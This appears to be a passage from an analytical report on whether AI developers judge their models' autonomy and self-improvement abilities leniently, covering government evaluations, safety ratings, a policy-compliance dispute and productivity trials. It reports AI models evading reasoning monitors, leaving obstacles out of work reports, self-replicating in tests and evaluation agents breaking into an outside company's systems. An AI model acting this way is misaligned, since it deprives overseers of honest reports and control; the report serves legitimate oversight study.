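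These targets were still far easier than most real ones. Each server had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and it stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers told the model which server to attack and made sure the server had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they did not test this step. The objection to the Fudan studies is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, but it still partly applies.

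By the time these results appeared, developers had mostly stopped giving verdicts on replication. OpenAI had made it a research topic in 2025. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6. A company that no longer publishes a verdict cannot be reading the evidence for it leniently, but a critic could reasonably ask why Anthropic thought replication needed less attention when measured success was rising steeply. AISI's judgement that real-world replication remained unlikely is a partial defence of the change.

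### Long tasks and AI research

AISI has also measured how well models handle long software tasks. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time. In hacking, the length of task that models completed half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI reported in May 2026 that this length was doubling faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. These results are broadly consistent with METR's finding that time horizons are lengthening rapidly, but they don't show whether developers had underestimated their models' abilities.

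AISI also runs simplified AI research tasks, but it wrote that its trends report was not meant to compare particular models or developers. Readers therefore can't use the report to check, for example, OpenAI's verdict that GPT-5 was below High for self-improvement. AISI's 2026 posts on the capabilities of particular frontier models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are about hacking.

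AISI mentions in its chapter on chemistry and biology that it judges models against companies' own thresholds, but it doesn't give the results. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so it may have disagreed with a developer in private. Neither AISI nor CAISI, its US counterpart, appears to have published a judgment on whether a model reaches a developer's threshold for automated research, or to have publicly contradicted a developer that ruled this out.

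Government tests can also understate what a model can do. After AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In mid-2026, AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. These results support Fudan's point that a weak set-up can hide an ability. That point applies equally to outside evaluators, and a company that spends more on running its models than an institute can afford may know of abilities the institute misses.

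One outside test of research ability found clear limits. R&D World described a study in which researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and a $3,000 budget for each. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the original papers' authors reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits developers' claims that their models can't yet replace a research staff. The study didn't measure how much the same models speed up researchers who work alongside them.

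### Models rated below their developers' claims

CAISI has published clearer disagreements with developers, but in these it found less capability than the developers reported. On the benchmarks that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model looked roughly equal to the leading US models. CAISI found that V4 fell behind on several other benchmarks, including a software-engineering test that CAISI had kept private and a set of hacking problems. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly. The list might still have suited US models, and a US government agency has some interest in finding that Chinese models lag.

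CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was closer to the developer's. Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. In July 2026, CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, but placed its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. AISI found a similar lag in hacking, where GLM-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek V4 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

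DeepSeek and Z.ai were advertising their models, and high scores help sell them. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability benefits from a low score instead. The V4 case shows that a developer's choice of tests can favour the result it wants, which is a reason to check safety tests in the same way. An institute could commit to a set of autonomy tests in advance and publish its results beside the developer's, but neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have done this for a developer's claim to have ruled out automated research.

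## What do raters and watchdogs conclude about developers' evidence?

Raters and watchdogs publicly judge developers far more often than government institutes do, but they run no tests of their own. Most of their grades are low, but a grade mainly reflects how much a company tests, discloses and promises. A company could do badly on all of these and still read its own evidence fairly. A few critics have come closer to testing for leniency by checking whether published results support a developer's individual claims to have ruled out a capability.

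### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest scheme. The latest edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered public documents up to June 3, along with survey answers from five of the companies, and summarised them in grading sheets. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. They applied an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

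One of the six domains, risk assessment, covers whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, explains how it drew out the model's best performance, and runs controlled trials of how much the model helps people do harm. It also covers independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, the highest grade in the domain. One reviewer praised Anthropic's evaluations for autonomous research, while another found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on AI research.

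SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only companies' written safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two SaferAI researchers scored the policies and two more checked the scores. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. No company scored above 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the score that depends on whether a policy states how much risk the company will accept and turns this into measurable thresholds tied to safeguards. These scores describe the policies of 2025, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026 after Anthropic and Google had revised their policies.

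| Company | Risk assessment, Future of Life Institute (2026) | Risk analysis and evaluation, Stelling and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 21% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 21% |
| Meta | D+ | 27% |
| xAI | D- | 21% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | No published policy to score |

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone until he stopped maintaining it in September 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer, collected public information on what they were doing, and weighted the criteria by how important he thought they were. In the last scores, Google DeepMind had 20% overall and Meta had 5%. He had never trusted the percentages much, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he saw the site mostly as "a collection of information".

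### What a low grade means

None of these grades comes from an independent review of the evidence on autonomy. Future of Life Institute staff could not verify what companies reported and had to assume it was true. Their grading sheets on autonomous research consist largely of the companies' own conclusions and reasons. The experts read that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "does not have a plausible chance of reaching a High threshold" for self-improvement. They also read that Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score on RE-Bench was below Google's alert threshold, and that Google had left out two of the suite's seven tasks because they needed internet access.

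The sheet also contains a verdict from Meta, so the company has said more on this subject than its earlier releases suggested. In its loss-of-control assessment, Meta judged its Muse Spark model too limited for the sustained, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. If any of these verdicts was too lenient, an expert who relied on the sheet would have been unlikely to notice.

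Credit for good tests does little to support a developer's verdict on a model when that verdict rests on other evidence. The institute credited Anthropic with "solid evaluations" of autonomous research when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic may deserve that credit. But Anthropic did not use its task-based tests to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. It relied on the trend in its capabilities index and on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, who drew on conversations with employees and on watching how research was going.

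The failing grades are even less informative about leniency. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for risk assessment because they had published almost nothing to assess, while a company that publishes a long and overconfident argument can still get a C+.

SaferAI's scores have a different limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The scores reflect whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. This also explains why Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind overall (21% to 20%), since Meta's policy had more explicit commitments and Google's left more to the company's discretion.

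Raters are better placed than someone reading only a model's test results to notice when a company changes its rules. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Stelling and colleagues took this from AI Lab Watch. The change was convenient for xAI, but the example concerns hacking, not autonomy, and does not prove why xAI dropped the thresholds.

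The Future of Life Institute panel found a similar retreat across the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). These pledges govern what a company does after it has found a danger, so weakening them may be unwise, but it doesn't show whether the company would recognise the danger in its test results.

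The panel found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This timing matters for automated research because the risk begins when a company's own researchers start using the model. These gaps make a lenient reading of the evidence more likely to go uncorrected, but they do not show that one occurred.

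### Do the published results support the verdicts?

Stein-Perlman's 2025 essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the models' results often looked strong, yet the companies concluded that the models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He also thought the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities, and that their reports omitted too much for outsiders to tell how large this problem was.

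These complaints imply three requirements for a valid rule-out. The company must say which results would have changed its mind and why results short of those mean the model lacks the dangerous ability. It must make a serious effort to get the model's best performance. It must also publish enough for an outsider to check its reasoning and its effort. A rule-out that doesn't meet these requirements may still be correct, since Stein-Perlman objects to the argument, not necessarily the conclusion.

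Stein-Perlman gave examples in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. OpenAI had said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered one test nearly saturated because its o3 model did so well on it, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results pointed towards a dangerous ability and "certainly don't seem to rule it out". OpenAI had not explained how it reached the opposite conclusion.

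In Stein-Perlman's example about autonomy, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. He replied that the company's results were well below the model's best performance on at least one test, and probably on more. If so, Anthropic's conclusion was lenient. But he considered the missing explanations worst for biological threats and hacking, so his harshest criticism does not fully apply to autonomy.

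Developers have since addressed some of these criticisms. By early 2026 OpenAI was treating its new models as High for biological risk, so it no longer needed to make the claim Stein-Perlman had attacked, that its models fell below that level. When it ruled out the next level, Critical, for GPT-5.5, it compared the model with numerical thresholds it had set in advance. Anthropic's August Risk Report gives an 85% mark for CoBench, so readers can tell roughly what result would have changed the company's mind. The Future of Life Institute grading sheets list many more ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as longer thinking time, repeated attempts, better tools, and versions trained to refuse less.

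Some of the explanations are still thin. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below High on self-improvement because it did only modestly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on internal research and engineering tests, but the threshold is based on a comparison with a mid-career engineer. A modest improvement is reassuring only if the previous model was well below the threshold, and a series of modest improvements will eventually cross any fixed threshold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared model reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and also called for more transparency from developers, though it examined only chemical and biological tests.

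Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticized Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5 in more detail. Most of the autonomy tests were saturated, so the verdict depended on a staff survey that Anthropic had described only loosely. As Greenblatt understood the rule, the model would stay below the threshold if most respondents thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

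Greenblatt objected that a model could pass under this rule and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. If even a quarter of the staff believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, he would take that as strong evidence that it might. In Anthropic's survey on the next model, Opus 4.6, five of the sixteen respondents (31%) said yes at first, which is more than Greenblatt's quarter but less than a majority.

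Even so, Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the company's threshold for automated research. He said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card. His confidence came from METR's time horizons, from the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big leap from earlier models, and from guesses about Anthropic's work that he admitted were hard to justify to anyone else. One commenter questioned the assumption, suggesting that Opus 4.5 might have had far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than the earlier Opus models. A few months later, METR similarly accepted the verdict on Opus 4.6 but not the published case for it.

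Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to build tasks that would take a person a week or two, publish the exact survey questions, survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and lower the pass mark. He blamed the weak evidence partly on Anthropic and partly on the difficulty of the problem, and thought the company was probably still evaluating capabilities better than most of its competitors. He would also have accepted Anthropic saying frankly that good evaluation had become too hard and that it was making its best guess, instead of presenting a guess as though the tests had settled the matter.

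### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a disagreement about a model's autonomy became a question of whether OpenAI had broken the law. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for hacking.

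Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy. The group read the policy as saying that a High rating for hacking alone required safeguards against a model that turns on its operators by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

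OpenAI replied that the policy requires the safeguards only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the policy's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

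Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since the model's less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The Midas Project and OpenAI therefore disagreed about what the policy required as well as about the evidence. If the Midas Project read the policy correctly, OpenAI had to apply the safeguards whatever the autonomy tests showed, and its fault was failing to follow its policy. Whether OpenAI read the evidence leniently matters only if its interpretation is right, because only then did the safeguard requirement depend on the conclusion about autonomy.

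On that interpretation, OpenAI's position is weak because it admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. An important safeguard therefore depended on an ability for which OpenAI's policy had set no threshold since 2025.

OpenAI also handled doubt in two different ways in the same release. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level for hacking, but it treated the model as High anyway. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, yet it concluded that the model lacked that ability. This difference could be reasonable if the hacking results were borderline and the autonomy results were clearly low. But outsiders cannot check that without a threshold, and the less cautious standard spared OpenAI the extra safeguards.

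The Midas Project's evidence was not decisive either. A model can lead every benchmark for autonomous work and still be unable to run a project for days, because a ranking compares it only with other models. METR had also forecast in November that OpenAI's models would probably stay below a 20-hour time horizon until April, which somewhat supports OpenAI's view that the model could not work alone for very long. OpenAI also took precautions when it released the model. It activated its safeguards against misuse for hacking, and *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release, called it "weird" that OpenAI restricted access more than Anthropic did for its own coding tool.

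OpenAI published its clarification together with the first model it covered, so nobody outside the company could have objected before the rule took effect. Nolan reports that California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling on the complaint appears to have followed.

### Shared sources and shared blind spots

Low marks for a company from several raters are only partly independent evidence, because one rater draws on the others' work. The Future of Life Institute's own panel grades companies' safety frameworks, but it bases this on indicators and evidence from SaferAI. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. It lists neither group as a source for its risk assessment grades, so those grades are more independent of the other two raters.

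Some of the same people are also involved in more than one of these groups. Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, sits on the institute's panel, and Calvin, who rejected OpenAI's reading of its policy, works for Encode. SaferAI helped write the safety policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that then came third in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and there is no sign that it changed the score. The raters' most important common source is the companies. If a company leaves an awkward result out of a system card, every rater who relies on that card will miss it.

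Excessive caution would be hard to detect with any of these schemes. The index's six risk assessment indicators all reward more testing, more disclosure or more outside scrutiny, and none lowers a company's grade for overstating a danger. The index also records whether companies have endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which suggests that its designers want companies to be more cautious. SaferAI marks down vague thresholds, but its criteria do not cover whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company would lose no marks for a precise threshold that was far too low.

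Critics who study individual verdicts sometimes side with the company, as Greenblatt did on Opus 4.5 and Stein-Perlman did when he judged that OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement was not too high. But accepting a company's claim that a model is below a threshold is different from catching a false alarm. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking without definitive evidence, the Midas Project asked for more safeguards and did not ask whether the rating was justified. If the model was in fact well below High, OpenAI had restricted its customers for no good reason, and none of the three rating schemes would have counted that as a mistake.

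## When have developers been stricter than their rules required?

Developers have gone beyond their own rules several times, but mostly over biological weapons and hacking. The one clear case on autonomy is a safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic wrote in February 2026 before its rules required one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement in November, but its rules required that rating once it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

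A developer that always resolved doubts in its own favor would take no precaution it could avoid, so a voluntary precaution is some evidence against leniency. It is strong evidence only if it also had a downside for the company and a careful outsider would not have called it late.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published the rating on November 17, 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI "determined" that Astra "meets the High threshold" and that Sol "does not reach" it. OpenAI uses this wording for findings. When it is unsure whether a model is High but acts as if it were, it says that it is *treating* the model as High. In June 2026, for instance, it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, even the cheapest, as High for hacking and biology, but said that none reached High for self-improvement.

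OpenAI based the November verdict on evaluations meant specifically for the High level, which it kept separate from tests it ran only for information. The different ratings for the two models also suggest that it was acting on test results rather than general caution. If it had been acting on general caution, it would probably have rated both models High for self-improvement, as it had rated the whole GPT-5.6 family for hacking and biology. Sol's lower rating is unsurprising, since *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Sol is not a weak model, though, since OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking, the same as Astra. Sol's lower rating probably matters little inside OpenAI, because researchers there can use Astra.

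The High rating had few visible consequences for OpenAI, which released both models at once and lowered the price that developers pay for Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) links to a report that some security researchers' work might be disrupted, but the disruption would come from safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to Sol as well as Astra, so it would presumably have needed most of them even without the self-improvement rating. The measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, are also not specific to self-improvement: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

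Rating Astra High for self-improvement added little to what OpenAI already had to do. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the same standard of security for that rating as for a High rating in hacking or biology, and Astra was already rated High for biology and Critical for hacking.

No outside evaluator appears to have asked for the rating. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking and alignment but has published no view on OpenAI's self-improvement threshold. Three days after the release, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models' AI research abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, which is consistent with the rating but does not confirm it. Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. That does not contradict the rating, because a model can reach High by being a very good assistant, even if it can't replace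 staff.

Mowshowitz accepted the rating but doubted the safeguards, and some of OpenAI's own results support him. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. He expects that monitoring a model's reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most, though for now it can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

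### Was the rating late?

OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, below High on September 3, about eleven weeks earlier. Three days after that rating, it announced its automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". OpenAI also wrote that many of its staff had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

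The usage figures OpenAI released with the announcement suggest that the September decision was close. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that coding agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labor. In June, the agents were still doing less than the people. If a day of agent work was worth about a third of a mid-career engineer's day, the agents would on average have given each researcher roughly the assistant that High requires.

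There are good reasons to distrust this arithmetic. Three agents doing easy work can't always replace one engineer who can do hard work. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher who used agents consumed a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while researchers at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. An average that depends on the heaviest users is weak evidence about a threshold that refers to *every* researcher. OpenAI also warned that research has many bottlenecks, so the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with such measures.

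The September verdict may therefore have been right, and eleven weeks is long enough for a better model to reach the High threshold. But OpenAI could also reasonably have given a precautionary High rating in September, as it had in February for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking capabilities.

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally", so an internal model may have reached High earlier. For automated research, the date of first internal use matters more than the release date. OpenAI had used both GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them, so Astra's effect on its research would have begun before November 17, when the public learned that the model had reached High.

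Outsiders can raise these questions only because OpenAI published the data. OpenAI also called for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, which suggests that it saw its own disclosure as voluntary. On November 18 it published a second set of measures, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which compares spending on agents with the cost of human labor and covers researchers' opinions, the number of experiments and OpenAI's version of Epoch's capabilities index. This disclosure is a better example of going beyond the rules than the rating is. It also worked against OpenAI's interests, since the September figures gave critics grounds to question a verdict that was three days old.

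### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report only for models that reached AI R&D-4, its older threshold for automating a junior researcher's job. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below that threshold. Its 2025 pilot report went further beyond the rules, because Anthropic had not yet committed to writing such reports.

These reports took Anthropic staff time and caused the company some embarrassment, since METR found faults in both. They did not delay a release or limit what customers could do with the models. METR accepted both conclusions, and no outsider appears to have called the reports unnecessary.

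The Opus 4.6 sabotage report is the best evidence of caution about autonomy, but it shows how Anthropic acted on its doubt, not how it read its evidence. Anthropic was lenient about the same model in its Risk Report of the same month, which left out the less reassuring first answers to its staff survey. The sabotage report may have contributed to this leniency, because once it was written, a mistaken verdict on the threshold would have done less harm and Anthropic had less reason to question a convenient survey result.

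### Precautions over weapons and hacking

Developers have more often acted on doubt about risks other than autonomy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Anthropic called the step precautionary, although its policy at the time already required it to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. The safeguards meant tighter security and filters that sometimes blocked harmless questions about biology.

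OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its framework did not strictly require this precaution.

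At least one outsider, Zach Stein-Perlman, had reason to think that OpenAI's caution over ChatGPT agent in July came late. He had argued that the biology results of o3, a model from the same family, already pointed towards a dangerous ability. On that view, OpenAI had given itself the benefit of the doubt with o3 and stopped doing so with ChatGPT agent. Its caution in July is not evidence that it had read the o3 results fairly.

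In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and offered the model only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their software. Anthropic's scaling policy set no capability threshold for hacking, so the decision appears to have been voluntary. The company gave up general sales of its best model until June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, finding a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

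A limited launch also has commercial uses. It promotes the product to customers and investors as exceptionally powerful, and it gives the company time to prepare a wider release. These benefits reduce the net cost, but they are unlikely to have fully made up for two months of lost general sales.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking

OpenAI first rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking as a precaution. It announced that it could not rule out that level and tightened its controls on that basis. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, later concluded that the model met the threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

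Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account.

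On the examples it published, OpenAI read its own threshold at least as strictly as the wording required. It could have argued that a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine are not "many" critical systems, but it did not.

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused any internal work that did not comply with the new controls until the work did comply. At launch it limited advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which OpenAI said came "with significant compute cost". Long independent work is one of the main reasons customers buy such a model, and the company warned them that its checks might stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to security.

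OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, but that pause does not belong on this list. It followed an incident in which AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI began to suspect that Astra might be Critical only after the incident. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will slow down after an accident, which is a weaker kind of caution than slowing down because of a test result.

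Once OpenAI found that the model had crossed the threshold, its rules required most of what it did. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. The work OpenAI did earlier, while it only suspected that the model had crossed the threshold, was voluntary. No outside evaluator appears to have called the rating excessive. The UK institute was surprised by how quickly Astra's successor beat its hardest hacking test, which suggests that OpenAI was not exaggerating.

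It is less clear whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI said they reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it released the model on September 3, two days after announcing the finding. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have caught the requests it didn't refuse. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, while Mowshowitz found it "pretty misaligned".

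### How much the caution proves

Critics can reply that a company loses little by being cautious once it has built the safeguards. A company that considers a missed threshold crossing nineteen times as bad as a false alarm should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 5%. If existing safeguards make a false alarm only a tenth as bad, that cut-off falls to about 0.5%. The company could then designate a model as dangerous while believing that the model almost certainly was not, so outsiders could learn very little from the designation about how the company had read the evidence.

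| Case | Finding or precaution | Did the developer's rules require it? | Were the safeguards largely ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Precaution | Yes, once Anthropic could not rule out the risk | Yes |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | Precaution | Not strictly | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage report (February 2026) | Precaution | No | Yes, after the pilot report |
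| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking (April 2026) | Voluntary restriction | Apparently not | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking (September 2026) | Precaution, then finding | Yes, after the finding | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, self-improvement (November 2026) | Finding | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six cases fit the critics' reply. GPT-5.3-Codex also fits, because OpenAI was cautious about its hacking, where safeguards were ready, but not about its long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz, an outsider, reasons similarly. He doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating for biology, but wrote that he would have worried more about the biology rating if they had not already been Critical for hacking.

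The developers of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra lacked adequate safeguards for a general release, and each accepted a delay while it built them. These cases refute the claim that developers become cautious only when they lose nothing by it. Both concern hacking, however, where a model either produces a working attack or does not, so a company that has watched its model take over a hardened computer cannot easily explain the result away. The speed of research has to be estimated, and the estimates leave a developer far more room to choose a convenient reading. A developer's honesty about hacking is therefore only modest evidence that it is honest about autonomy.

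A developer can also look candid when it is late to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that the ability behind the threshold doubles every four months, as Newsroom America says METR's time horizon did in its original plot. A developer that rated its models at half their true ability would declare the crossing four months late, and one that rated them 30% too low would be about two months late. Both might still earn praise for admitting it. As models improve, even a lenient developer will eventually announce that they have crossed every fixed threshold, so readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether a developer is lenient or fair.

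The GPT-6.2 Astra rating is weaker evidence in either direction partly because OpenAI had something to gain from it. OpenAI had publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a High rating shows progress towards that goal. The date when an internal model first met the standard for High would be more informative than the rating. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing its test results for the models its researchers used between September and November, along with the score it treated as the threshold for High.

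## Do outsiders sometimes see less capability than developers do?

Outsiders have several times rated AI's capabilities lower than did the people who build it or work with it every day. If companies always played down what their models can do, this should rarely happen. Some of the low ratings came from careful measurement and have held up, but others, mostly forecasts, were wrong.

### METR's productivity trials

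The best-known low estimate of AI capability from an outside evaluator comes from METR's randomized trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 programmers working on mature open-source projects, with which they had five years' experience on average. The trial randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

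The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers thought the work had taken 80% of the usual time when it had taken 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80).

The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, because the tools are old and people who know a project very well may have the least to gain from help. But the error in the programmers' own estimates could well persist with newer tools, and companies still rely on such estimates.

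METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

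METR considered these figures a poor guide to the true effect, because the programmers and tasks that AI would help most were dropping out of the trial. More programmers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If AI sped up only a third of someone's tasks, tenfold, and that person withheld exactly those tasks, the trial would record no speedup. Programmers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

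An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports METR's suspicion. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld would probably have shown larger gains. The size of those gains can't be estimated because the tasks were never submitted.

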